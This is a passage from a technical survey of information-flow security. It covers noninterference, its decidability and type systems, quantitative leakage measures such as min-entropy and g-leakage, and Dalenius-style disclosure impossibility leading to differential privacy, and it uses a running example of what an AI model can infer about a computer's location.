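The copies share the public input g but have separate secrets. The original program is noninterfering exactly when the last line can never fail. Here it fails for h1 = 01 and h2 = 10. A single run of the combined program shows the failure, so engineers can use existing tools for finding ordinary errors. These tools may work poorly on programs with loops, because when one copy runs after the other, the tool may need a nearly complete description of what the loop computes to prove that the results agree.

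Systems that make random or unspecified choices need a different definition, because their output can vary even when the secret stays the same. *Generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public inputs and outputs of the other. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) explains that this is not a k-safety property for any k. A tester cannot prove a violation just by observing runs, however many, because the missing third run might still be possible.

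A condition on possible outputs can also be too weak. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h, and its specification leaves the choice open. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, but a programmer could implement this specification with a system that always outputs h. Even if the system picks among the three options with equal probability, its output gives an observer evidence about h, because it outputs 1 two times in three when h is 1 and one time in three when h is 0.

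### What it costs to check

No algorithm can decide noninterference for all programs, even if we consider only programs that always halt. Given any program P that needs no input, we can build a program Q with a secret input h and a public input n. Q runs P for n steps, then outputs h if P has stopped and 0 otherwise. If P never stops, Q always outputs 0 and is noninterfering. If P stops after 5,000 steps, Q outputs the secret whenever n is at least 5,000. An algorithm that decided noninterference would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. As with derivability, a search can eventually find a leak in any program that has one, but no method can confirm safety in every case.

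The problem becomes decidable for programs that have no loops and whose variables are all either true or false, and Yasuoka and Terauchi proved that it is then coNP-complete. A leak has a short proof, which is a public input and two secrets for which the outputs differ. Confirming safety is hard even for programs that output "F and b", where F is a logical formula whose variables are all secret and b is one more secret bit. If no setting of the variables makes F true, the output is always false, but if some setting does, the output under that setting equals b. The program is therefore noninterfering exactly when F can never be true, and checking that is coNP-complete.

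The check can be fast for a machine with a modest number of states. It tracks two copies of the machine that start in the same state. Each public action moves both copies, while a secret action moves only one. The machine is insecure exactly when the copies can reach a pair of states that look different to the public user. A machine with 1,000 states has a million pairs, which a computer can search quickly. But a program with 60 bits of memory can have 2^60 states, so a method that is polynomial in the number of states can still be far too slow.

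Most real systems let some secret information out by an approved route, such as an encryption device or an officer who declassifies documents. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for this with conditions on when a group may interfere. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) extended these conditions to later actions, so that a secret message may affect public outputs only if encryption follows. Another approach specifies which components may pass information to which others. A high component H may send to a downgrader D, and D to a low component L, but H may not send to L directly. The original test then gives false alarms, because deleting H's action changes what L sees even when D has properly released the fact that H acted.

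Several researchers have proposed better definitions for such policies. Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2018), in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, determined how hard each one is to check on a system with finitely many states:

| Definition | What L's view may depend on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P-security | Only actions of components that may send to L directly | Polynomial |
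| IP-security | Also actions that a chain of permitted messages could have reported to L | Polynomial |
| TA-security | As above, but not the relative order of two actions if no sender could have known it | Polynomial |
| TO-security | Only what the senders had themselves observed, and their own actions | Undecidable |

The system in the undecidable case is finite, but TO-security compares complete histories of what the components observed, and those histories can be arbitrarily long.

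Programs whose procedures call one another need a stack to track unfinished calls, and the stack can grow without limit. Theorists model such programs as *pushdown systems*. In *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties*, D'Souza, Holla and colleagues proved that 14 conditions that serve as building blocks for most noninterference properties of event sequences are all undecidable for pushdown systems. One of these conditions requires that deleting the last confidential event from any run leave a run that is also possible, though events that are neither visible nor confidential may differ.

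The proof for this condition builds a system whose runs list snapshots of a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. Each complete list begins with a starting snapshot and ends with an accepting one. Runs that start with a confidential event c may list any snapshots between these two, but runs without c must contain at least one illegal step. Deleting c from a run therefore leaves another possible run unless the list records a correct computation. Such a list exists exactly when the machine accepts some input, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it does.

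D'Souza, Holla and colleagues point out that undecidable components do not immediately make the properties built from them undecidable. D'Souza and Raghavendra (2016) later proved that several well-known properties of event sequences are undecidable even for systems whose only unbounded memory is a single counter.

These results concern whole sequences of events, but comparing only a program's final outputs can be much easier. Sun, Tang and Chen (2010), in *Secure Information Flow by Model Checking Pushdown System*, applied self-composition to programs with procedures and used an existing tool to check the result. A single stack is enough if the two copies of the program run one after the other. In their experiments, two more compact forms of self-composition made the check much faster.

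Noninterference can be decidable even for systems with unbounded memory. A *Petri net* models a system as places that hold tokens, with transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. The number of tokens can grow without limit, but a transition cannot test whether a place is empty. In *On the Decidability of Non Interference over Unbounded Petri Nets*, Best, Darondeau and Gorrieri (2011) proved that noninterference is decidable for these nets, with or without a downgrader. Their definition considers every system that might interact with the secret part of the net, but for the version based on sequences of visible events, they found that it is enough to compare the whole net with the same net without its secret transitions. The result relies on the observer being able to tell the public transitions apart. Comparing two nets in which different transitions can look alike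 is undecidable in general.

Researchers are still working out which cases are decidable. HyperLTL, a logic for describing relations among several runs, can express generalized noninterference. *Logics for Context-Free Hyperproperties* (Winter and Zimmermann, 2026) explains that checking a finite-state system against any HyperLTL formula is decidable, but the worst-case time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula. For pushdown systems, the same problem is undecidable. Winter and Zimmermann extended the logic with conditions that use a stack and found a large class of formulas for which checking finite-state systems is decidable.

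### Type systems and secure multi-execution

A programmer can obtain noninterference without deciding whether an arbitrary program has it. One way is to write the program under rules strict enough to guarantee the property. A *security type system* labels each variable as high (secret) or low (public) and checks the text of the program against rules such as these:

- The program may assign an expression to a low variable only if the expression contains no high variables.
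- Inside a branch or loop whose condition mentions a high variable, the program may not assign to any low variable.

The second rule catches the login check. The whole check needs only a quick pass through the program, and every program that passes is noninterfering if it always finishes. The type system is therefore a sound check, but it rejects some safe programs. As Barthe and colleagues point out, one of them is "output := secret; output := 0", which overwrites the secret before anyone sees it. The doubling program above fails too, because it assigns to out inside a branch on 2h. Sun and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which l and x are low and h and y are high:

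```
if l then y := h
if not l then x := y
```

The program never executes both assignments, so h cannot reach x. The type system rejects the program because it tracks the flows from h to y and from y to x but not when each occurs. A programmer can often rewrite a rejected program, or use self-composition for the parts that fail the type check.

In 2010, Dominique Devriese and Frank Piessens proposed *secure multi-execution*, which enforces noninterference while a program runs. The computer runs one copy of the program for each security level. The low copy receives the real public inputs but a fixed dummy value in place of every secret, and only its low outputs reach the public. The high copy receives all the real inputs, but the computer releases only its high outputs. The public output cannot depend on the secret because the copy that produces it never receives the secret.

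If the original program is noninterfering, secure multi-execution leaves its public outputs unchanged, since the dummy value and the real secret would produce the same ones. If the program leaks, secure multi-execution changes its behaviour. With a dummy password of 00, the login check would accept 00 and reject everything else, including the correct password. The office query from the running example would look up John's machine in a dummy list of locations and return a room unrelated to where he sits.

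This method requires the computer to run the program once for every security level and to coordinate the copies to keep response times from leaking information about the secret. Some programs, such as the login check, must also reveal a little about a secret to be useful. Noninterference rules out even the one bit that a login check returns, so owners of such programs need a way to measure how much an output reveals.

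### Why the property does not stop inference

Noninterference was not designed to stop people from drawing conclusions from permitted information. Goguen and Meseguer said in 1982 that their approach did not address this problem. In their 1984 follow-up, *Unwinding and Inference Control*, they described a method for proving noninterference and treated inference control as a separate problem, "not closely related" to it.

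In the running example, whether noninterference holds depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Suppose the boundary encloses the company's database. The secret input is the table of locations, and the outputs are the replies to computer(John) and office(John). If someone moves mars from A626 to B101 and changes nothing else, the reply to office(John) changes from A626 to B101, so releasing that reply violates noninterference.

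Now suppose the boundary encloses only an AI model that reads the two replies and knows how the programmer defined office. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Noninterference compares runs that differ only in the secret input.
2. The model's inputs are the two replies and its background knowledge. The table of locations is not among them.
3. Changing the table while keeping the model's inputs fixed has no effect on the model, so the model is noninterfering.
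4. The model's inputs still imply that mars is in A626.
5. A model able to replace equals by equals can therefore deduce the position of mars and print it without violating noninterference.

The definition considers every combination of a secret and a public input, including combinations that could never occur together. That is why step 3 can move mars while keeping the office reply fixed, even though in reality the move would have changed the reply. Similarly, the one-line program "out := l" is noninterfering even if the public input l completely determines the secret h. Noninterference guarantees that the output reveals nothing about the secret beyond what the public inputs already reveal, so the guarantee is empty if they already reveal everything.

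An analyst could try to make noninterference block the deduction by treating the office reply as a secret input to the model. The model's output would then have to be the same wherever John sat. This would block the deduction but, like labels on the secret locations, would also prevent the model from saying where John's office is. Noninterference restricts which inputs may affect an output, but the owner wants to allow one use of an input and forbid another.

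### Drawing the boundary at the source

A defender of noninterference can reply that the boundary in the example should instead enclose the database, where the test correctly detects the leak. If the released data do not depend on the secret, nothing anyone computes from them can depend on it either. Let f(h, l) be the data the database releases. If f(h, l) = f(h', l), then M(f(h, l)) = M(f(h', l)) for every model M. The owner does not need to examine M, and replacing it with a more capable model does not weaken the guarantee.

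Noninterference is the right approach when the secret can reach readers only through programs that its owner controls, and readers can do their work without any output that depends on the secret. A company can keep the key that signs its software away from every program that answers customers. A bank can answer one customer's questions without opening anyone else's records. Developers of language-model agents can likewise keep a confidential file away from any component that writes public messages.

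The reply is less helpful when the permitted data must depend on the secret to be useful. Under the programmer's definition, any query that correctly reports where John sits depends on where his computer stands. Average salaries likewise depend on individual salaries. The owner can withhold such answers or accept that they reveal something about the secret.

It also fails when the secret and the permitted data are connected outside the system, as when the personnel department types the office numbers into its own table. The database is then noninterfering, but readers can still work out where mars is. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, distinguishes information flow, which involves cause and effect, from information sharing. The personnel table and the table of locations share information because both describe the same building, even though no program carries data from one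 to the other. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users could learn things outside the system, but left this out of their model.

Many of the conclusions a developer might want to keep from an AI model are of this kind. A customer's illness affects what they buy through their own decisions, and a shop has no program to check for that dependence. A boundary around the source of the secret would have to include the customer. The shop can keep medical records away from the model within its own systems, but the model could still infer the illness from the purchases.

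## Measuring how much is revealed: quantitative information flow

A login check and a program that prints the password both violate noninterference. The owner of a long password can accept the login check but not the other program, because one wrong guess rules out almost nothing. *Quantitative information flow* distinguishes such programs by measuring, usually in bits, how much an output reveals to an observer about a secret.

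### Four measures of leakage

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) applies the main measures to both programs. The password has two bits and is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The login check compares it with the guess 01 and outputs 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. The full copy outputs the password itself. An observer's *prior* is the set of probabilities they assign to the possible secrets before seeing the output.

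*Shannon entropy* measures uncertainty by summing p × log₂(1/p) over the possible secrets, where p is each secret's probability. Four equally likely passwords therefore have 2 bits of entropy. The login check outputs 0 a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise it outputs 1, which leaves three equally likely passwords, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. On average, 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits remain, so the Shannon leakage is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

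*Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which an output raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Before the login check runs, that chance is 1/4. Afterwards, it is 1 if the output is 0 and 1/3 if the output is 1. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The chance has doubled, so the leakage is 1 bit.

*Guessing entropy* is the average number of guesses an observer needs when trying the most likely secrets first. It is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 before the login check and 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75 after it, a reduction of 0.75 guesses.

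*Channel capacity* is the maximum Shannon leakage over all priors. The login check has a capacity of 1 bit, which it reaches when the password is 01 with probability one half.

| Measure | Login check | Full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 0.811 bits | 2 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Guessing-entropy leakage | 0.75 guesses | 1.5 guesses |
| Channel capacity | 1 bit | 2 bits |

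Geoffrey Smith proposed min-entropy leakage in 2009 because Shannon leakage can rank programs in the wrong order. Aarhus University's lecture *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduces his example of two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. An all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. A nine-bit program always prints the last nine bits. The Shannon leakage is about 8.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the nine-bit program. Yet an observer of the all-or-nothing program can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight, and an observer of the nine-bit program only one time in 2^55. Min-entropy leakage ranks them correctly, at about 61 bits and 9 bits.

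Programs with the same min-entropy leakage can also pose different risks. A program that always prints all but the last three bits of the secret leaks 61 bits too, and its observer can always narrow the secret to eight values. This program is worse than the all-or-nothing program if the observer may try several guesses, but the all-or-nothing program may be worse if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, because its observer can wait to guess until the secret appears in full.

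### What John's office reveals about mars

In the running example, suppose the company stops releasing computer(John) and releases only office(John) = A626. John is equally likely to use any of four computers, one of which is mars. Each computer is equally likely to stand in any of eight rooms, independently of the others and of which one John uses. The user's chance of guessing where mars stands changes as follows:

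1. Before the release, every room has probability 1/8.
2. With probability 1/4, John uses mars, and then mars is certainly in A626.
3. With probability 3/4, John uses another computer. His office then says nothing about mars, which is in A626 with probability 1/8.
4. The total probability of A626 is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/8 = 11/32, or about 34%.
5. The chance of a correct guess has risen by a factor of (11/32)/(1/8) = 11/4, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(11/4) ≈ 1.46 bits.

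Each of the other seven rooms now has probability 3/32. The Shannon entropy falls from 3 bits to about 2.77, a leakage of only 0.23 bits. Since mars could still be in any of the eight rooms, its position is not derivable, and a check for derivability would allow this release. But the user's best guess is now almost three times as likely to be right.

Now suppose the company also releases the name of John's computer. If it is mars, the user knows that mars is in A626. If it is any other machine, the user's chance of guessing the room goes back to 1/8. The average chance is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/8 = 11/32, the same as before, so the min-entropy leakage is still 1.46 bits. The user would have guessed A626 anyway and has only learned whether the guess is reliable. But the Shannon leakage rises to 0.75 bits, even though the computer's name alone leaks nothing about the room and the office alone leaks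 only 0.23 bits.

### Averages and single runs

These measures average over all possible outputs, so a program can have a low score even if it occasionally reveals a secret in full. The low average is little help to an owner whose secret was revealed. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that Shannon's average suits a communication line used many times, while an attacker may see only one output. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) likewise warns that averaging can make the measures inadequate.

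An analyst can also measure the leakage from a single run. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider proposed a measure based on how far an output moves the observer's belief towards the truth. For a deterministic program, it equals log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the observer gave to that output. A rejected guess at the two-bit password leaks log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits and an accepted one leaks 2 bits. Their average, weighted by probability, is the Shannon leakage of 0.811 bits.

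Measuring leakage as the entropy before a run minus the entropy after it can give absurd results. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a program that outputs a if the secret is 00 and b if it is 10 or 11. The observer's prior is 7/8 for 00 and 1/16 for each of the others. Output b proves that the first bit is 1, but the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because the observer was confident that the secret was 00 and now considers 10 and 11 equally likely. The measured leakage is therefore −0.33 bits.

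Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using the prior both to choose the observer's guess and to judge how good it was. Their measure judges the old and new guesses against the best available account of what the secret could be. After output b, the old guess of 00 has no chance of being right and the new guess has a one-half chance, so the observer has gained.

### Checking a limit on leakage

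An owner who can tolerate some leakage will want to limit it. Yasuoka and Terauchi's *bounding problem* is to decide whether a given program leaks at most a given amount q. When q = 0, this amounts to checking noninterference, provided the prior gives every secret a nonzero probability.

Two runs are enough to expose a violation of noninterference, but showing that a program exceeds a larger limit takes more. To prove that its capacity exceeds 1 bit, a tester needs three runs with the same public input and three different outputs. For a limit of 10 bits the tester needs 1,025 runs, and for a limit of q bits the number is 2^q, rounded down, plus one. An engineer can run that many copies of the program side by side and check that at least two outputs always agree. No single number of runs is enough for every q, so the bounding problem is not a k-safety property for any k when q is part of the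 input. Yasuoka and Terauchi proved this for all four measures.

If q is fixed, the same formula gives the number of runs needed for min-entropy leakage, provided all secrets are equally likely and the program has no public input. Under these conditions, five runs are enough for guessing entropy when q = 1. For Shannon leakage, no number of runs is enough, even when q is fixed. Suppose a tester finds a million runs with a million different outputs. A larger program could contain all of these runs and give the same output for all its other secrets, which could vastly outnumber the first million. Its Shannon leakage would be close to zero, so the tester cannot infer the average leakage from the million runs. Public inputs create the same problem for min-entropy and guessing entropy, because these measures then average over the public inputs too.

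Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, describe these differences in terms of what testing can show. If a system violates a *safety* hyperproperty, the violation shows up in some finite set of finite runs. A *liveness* hyperproperty is one that no finite set of finite runs can refute. For min-entropy and guessing entropy, "at most q" is a safety hyperproperty, so a tester can refute it. "More than q" is a liveness hyperproperty, but a tester can confirm it by finding enough different outputs. For Shannon entropy, both are liveness hyperproperties, and testing can neither refute nor confirm either.

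The bounding problem is also computationally harder than noninterference, because measuring leakage involves counting. For programs with no loops and only true-or-false variables, bounding is PP-hard and noninterference is coNP-complete. Let F be a logical formula with n secret variables, and consider a program that outputs the setting of the variables if it makes F true and "no" otherwise. The program's capacity depends on its number of possible outputs, which is the number of settings that make F true, plus one for "no" if any setting makes F false. Deciding whether the capacity exceeds log₂(2^(n−1) + 1) bits therefore decides whether more than half of the settings make F true, which is the standard PP-complete problem. Two runs with different outputs are enough to show that the program leaks something, but no small set of runs is enough to show whether more than half of the settings make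 F true.

The table gives the results for equally likely secrets and no public input. The entries marked "open" were unresolved in 2012.

| Question about a true-or-false program | Min-entropy or guessing entropy | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, q part of the input: is the leakage at most q? | PP-hard | PP-hard |
| No loops, q fixed: is it at most q? | coNP-complete | Open |
| No loops, q fixed: is it more than q? | NP-complete | Open |
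| Loops allowed, q part of the input: is it at most q? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard |

Checking a fixed limit of q bits is no harder in theory than checking noninterference, but the number of program copies needed still doubles with every extra bit. A limit of 20 bits takes more than a million copies. A person or program can instead write a proof that covers all runs at once, and *Hyper Hoare Logic* provides rules for such proofs when the number of runs is unlimited. Analysts can also estimate leakage with *model counters*, tools that count the variable assignments that make a formula true. *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator* (2022) uses this method because its authors do not expect any polynomial-time algorithm to compute the entropy.

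### Comparing a program with a specification

Comparing how much two programs leak can be easier than measuring how much either one leaks. Yasuoka and Terauchi found that checking whether program A leaks no more than program B under *every* prior is a 2-safety problem, and is coNP-complete for programs without loops. If the comparison instead uses a single prior, with all secrets equally likely, it is not a k-safety property for any k, and it is at least as hard as counting the variable assignments that make a Boolean formula true.

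Program A passes exactly when, for each public input, any two secrets that produce different outputs in A also produce different outputs in B. Suppose A distinguishes 00 from 11 and B does not. An observer who is sure that the secret is one of these two, and thinks them equally likely, learns one bit from A and nothing from B. If B distinguishes every pair that A does, A's output can be worked out from B's output and the public input, so no observer can learn more from A than from B.

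An owner can use this by writing a short program that reveals exactly what is acceptable, then checking that the real program reveals no more. For a login system, the short program might compare the password with the user's guess once. The owner doesn't have to choose a prior or calculate leakage in bits, but does have to state which distinctions between secrets the output may reveal.

### Bounds that are cheap to compute

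Counting a program's possible outputs gives a quick upper bound on how much it leaks. If there are N possible outputs, seeing the output raises the average chance of guessing the secret by at most a factor of N. For each output, the probability that it occurs and the observer's best guess is right is at most the probability of the most likely secret, which is the chance of guessing correctly without seeing any output. Adding these probabilities over all N outputs gives at most N times that chance, so the min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ N bits.

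*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) shows that log₂ N is also the channel capacity of a deterministic program. The program's Shannon leakage equals the entropy of its output. That entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when all N outputs are equally likely, and some prior always makes them so. If the program also has a public input, N is the largest number of outputs possible for any single public input.

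Counting the outputs a program's format allows gives an easy upper bound on leakage, even though counting those it actually produces may be hard. A system that can answer only yes or no leaks at most 1 bit per answer, whatever it computes internally. The same method works for response times if the designer rounds them to a few values. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, derived min-entropy bounds on leakage to attackers who time a cryptographic system that uses blinding, a standard defence against such attacks. Free text allows so many different outputs that the bound from counting them is usually too large to be useful.

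The bounds add up over repeated queries. Two answers with N₁ and N₂ possible values have at most N₁ × N₂ combinations, so together they leak at most log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can therefore leak at most 20 bits. A user who can ask "is the secret larger than g?" can reach that limit by halving the range each time, which is enough to find one value among more than a million. A login check also answers yes or no, but twenty fixed guesses leak at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, because there are only 21 possible results (one of the guesses is right, or none is).

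Adding the leakage of separate reports, measured at a particular prior, can underestimate their combined leakage. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, give the example of a report on a one-bit secret that is right nine times in ten. Suppose the observer is already 90% sure that the secret is 1. A report of 0 only makes the two values equally likely, so a single report never improves the observer's best guess and its min-entropy leakage is zero. Two independent reports of 0 make 0 the better guess. With two reports, the average chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.9 to 0.972, so their combined leakage is 0.11 bits.

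If the random errors in the answers are independent, an owner can avoid this mistake by adding the answers' capacities, where a capacity is the largest leakage over all priors. Kawamoto and colleagues also show that this sum can be too low if the errors are dependent. In their example, a system outputs a random bit, then a second bit that shows whether the first differs from the secret. Either bit alone reveals nothing, so its capacity is zero, but together they reveal the secret. Counting possible outputs still gives a valid bound, because two answers with two possible values each can reveal at most 2 bits in total.

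Bounds that hold for every prior can be much higher than the leakage under an observer's actual prior. In another of Kawamoto and colleagues' examples, ten uses of a noisy system leak 0.13 bits, but the capacity bound is 4.11 bits. They lowered the bound to 0.74 bits by setting aside a secret with a prior probability of 0.01 and adding a small allowance for the resulting error.

### What later computation can and cannot add

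Processing an output without any other access to the secret cannot reveal more about the secret than the output did. This is the *data processing inequality*. Let X be the secret, Y the released data and Z anything computed from Y, possibly using random choices unrelated to X. Then the leakage from X to Z is at most the leakage from X to Y, because anyone who has Y could compute Z themselves. The best guess of X from Y is therefore at least as good as the best guess from Z.

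The inequality holds for average Shannon and min-entropy leakage, but not for every measure. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) gives an example in which further processing raises one measure from 13/180 to 2/27, and proposes an alternative measure that processing cannot raise. The inequality can also fail in a single run. Soares and colleagues describe a system that reports a yes-or-no answer correctly two times in three. A second step then changes half of the "yes" reports to "no" and leaves every "no" unchanged. On average, the chance of guessing the answer falls from 2/3 to 7/12. But if the truth is "no" and the system wrongly reports "yes", the second step may change the report to "no", and an observer who would have guessed wrong now guesses right.

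An owner can use the inequality to bound the chance that any reader, however capable, guesses the secret. Suppose the eight rooms are on two floors of four, and the company releases only the floor where John sits. Each room on that floor now has probability 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/8 = 5/32 of containing mars, compared with 4/32 before. The leakage is log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.32 bits. An AI model that reads only the floor has at most a 5/32 chance of guessing the position of mars, provided it has no other information relevant to the secret.

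The inequality does not usefully limit what a model can infer from inputs that already contain the secret. In the original version of the running example, all 3 bits leaked when the company released John's computer and office to a reader who knew how the programmer defined office. A weak model may fail to connect the two answers, and a strong one may print A626, but both comply with the inequality because neither reveals more than the inputs contained. A more capable model can come closer to the upper bound, but it does not change the bound. Measures of *usable information* account for differences in capability by counting only what a stated class of predictors can extract.

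To apply the inequality to an AI model, the analyst has to include the training data in Y, along with the documents the model reads in use. If the model learned during training that mars stands on the third floor, it has another source of information about the secret, and those documents alone no longer limit what it can infer. For a model trained on much of the public internet, the limit is whatever all of that text and the new documents reveal together, which nobody can calculate.

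### When one bit is the one that matters

A limit in bits treats all parts of the secret alike. Suppose a medical record has 1,000 bits, and one of them says whether the patient has a certain infection. A program that prints only this bit may leak 1 bit out of 1,000, and so may a program that prints one binary digit of the patient's file number. A 1-bit limit on leakage permits either program.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a measure called *maximal leakage* for an owner who does not know which part of the secret an attacker wants. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing any property of the secret, so a leakage of ℓ bits means that no such chance rises by more than a factor of 2^ℓ. If an attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no property, a limit of 1 bit allows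 that chance to reach 100%. To keep it at or below 55%, the owner would have to limit the leakage to log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits.

Measuring leakage of the sensitive bit by itself can also mislead, because the figure can look negligible even when everyone with a rare condition loses their privacy. If one patient in a thousand has an infection, an observer who always guesses "not infected" is right 99.9% of the time. A program that outputs the true result raises this to 100%, but its min-entropy leakage is only 0.0014 bits and its Shannon leakage is about 0.011 bits.

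The *g-leakage* framework lets the analyst set what each guess is worth to the attacker. If a correct guess of "infected" is worth 1 and a correct guess of "not infected" is worth 1/999, either guess has an expected value of 0.001 before the announcement. Afterwards the attacker is always right, so the expected value is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 1/999 = 0.002. The value has doubled, so the g-leakage is 1 bit. Whatever the prior and the values assigned to guesses, g-leakage never exceeds the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) therefore calls this maximum the most robust estimate of leakage. An owner who uses it does not have to guess what an attacker wants, but may have to withhold outputs that would have been harmless.

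### Dependence on the prior

Most of the figures in this section would change with a different prior. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that a login check on a random 64-bit password has a Shannon leakage of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. If the observer thinks the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, the same check leaks one bit. People choose passwords such as birthdays and pets' names, so the figure for random passwords may be far too low for an attacker who knows the owner.

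Releasing John's office leaks 1.46 bits to a user who thinks he is equally likely to use any of the four computers. The same release leaks 3 bits to a colleague who knows that he uses mars, because it reveals the exact position of mars, but it reveals nothing about mars to a colleague who knows that he uses neptune. The attacker's information may also be wrong or out of date, and Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extended min-entropy leakage to cover observers with mistaken beliefs.

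Although the company cannot find out what every reader believes, it can bound the leak by counting the rooms. With eight possible answers, the release leaks at most 3 bits of min-entropy to any reader, whatever they already know. The bound limits only the factor by which a reader's chance of guessing correctly rises, so their final chance still depends on how much they knew beforehand.

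## What the observer already knows: disclosure impossibility and differential privacy

Measures of leakage depend on what the observer believed beforehand, which an owner seldom knows. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. An owner who met this goal would not need to know the observer's prior beliefs. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, announced a proof that no useful database can meet the goal against every kind of background knowledge, and Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, gave the full argument.

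### Why a useful release can always complete a hint

Dwork and Naor begin with an example in which a person's exact height is secret and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer learns little about her height from this hint alone, but can calculate her exact height once the average is published. This works even if Gross is not in the database. An analyst who makes the closed-world assumption would miss this inference, because the hint is not in the database either.

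The same thing can happen with almost any useful release. Suppose the secret is whether Smith has an infection. A hospital is about to publish whether the average age of its patients is over 50, and nobody can predict the answer better than a coin toss. Someone who has seen the data tells the observer only whether the yes-or-no answers to these two questions match. This hint alone doesn't change the observer's belief about Smith, because both answers about the average age are equally likely. Once the hospital publishes its answer, the observer can combine it with the hint to work out whether Smith is infected.

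Dwork and Naor extend this trick to longer secrets:

1. Let w be the string of yes-or-no answers that the release provides, and let y be a secret of ℓ bits.
2. The person preparing the hint picks a random seed s and feeds s and w into an *extractor*, a function that turns a long, hard-to-guess string into a shorter one that looks random. The result is a string r of ℓ bits.
3. The hint consists of s and a copy of y in which every bit is flipped where r has a 1.
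4. An observer with the release computes r from w and s, then flips the same bits back to recover y. Without the release, the hint looks like random bits.

The proof needs three assumptions. First, nobody can guess all the answers, w, in one try with a probability above 2^−(3ℓ+m), where m is a safety margin. The answers may be related to the secret, and the 3ℓ ensures that they almost always remain hard to guess even for someone who knows it. For a 10-bit secret (ℓ = 10) and a 20-bit margin (m = 20), the limit is 2^−50. Second, the data must be likely to contain a secret of the right length. Third, the release must rarely give a secret away by itself, since otherwise the observer would not need a hint.

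Adding noise to the answers does not remove the problem. If the observer learns most of w but gets some bits wrong, the hint can include data for correcting the errors. The proof then requires w to be harder to guess, because the correction data reveal part of it. The attack also takes little computation whenever finding a secret in the raw data does, so an owner can't rely on the attack being too slow.

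Few people will ever receive a hint like this, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". The theorem shows that an owner who promises to reveal nothing new about anyone has to exclude some background knowledge from the promise. It does not show how often useful releases do harm. Encryption can meet a goal much like Dalenius's because the intended recipient has a key and the eavesdropper does not, but with a database, the researcher the owner wants to inform may also be the adversary.

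### No free lunch

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala reached a related conclusion in 2011 by considering how the data came about. Suppose a release method is accurate enough that an observer can almost always tell two databases apart from its output, and the answer to a sensitive question is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. If a coin toss decided which database is the real one, the observer has a 50% chance of guessing the sensitive answer before the release and is almost certain of it afterwards. Their "no free lunch" theorem covers questions with any number of possible answers, and it implies that no method can be both useful and private for every process that might have produced the data.

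Suppose a disease is so contagious that either all 100 patients in a hospital ward catch it or none do. The hospital publishes the number of cases with a random error of one or two. A figure near 100 shows that Smith, one of the patients, is ill. If each patient had instead caught the disease independently with probability one half, the hospital might use the same method to publish a figure of 52, and readers would learn almost nothing about whether Smith is ill.

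A guarantee about an observer's beliefs must therefore state which data-generating processes it covers. The usual assumption is that, given what the observer already knows, one person's record reveals nothing about another's. A weaker assumption allows connections between records but limits their strength. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed a framework called Pufferfish, in which the data's owner lists the secrets to protect, which pairs of statements an observer must not be able to tell apart, and which processes the observer might think produced the data.

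### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. A randomised method K is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 0, every database produces the same outputs with the same probabilities, which is noninterference for a randomised program. Any release that depends on the data therefore needs an ε above 0.

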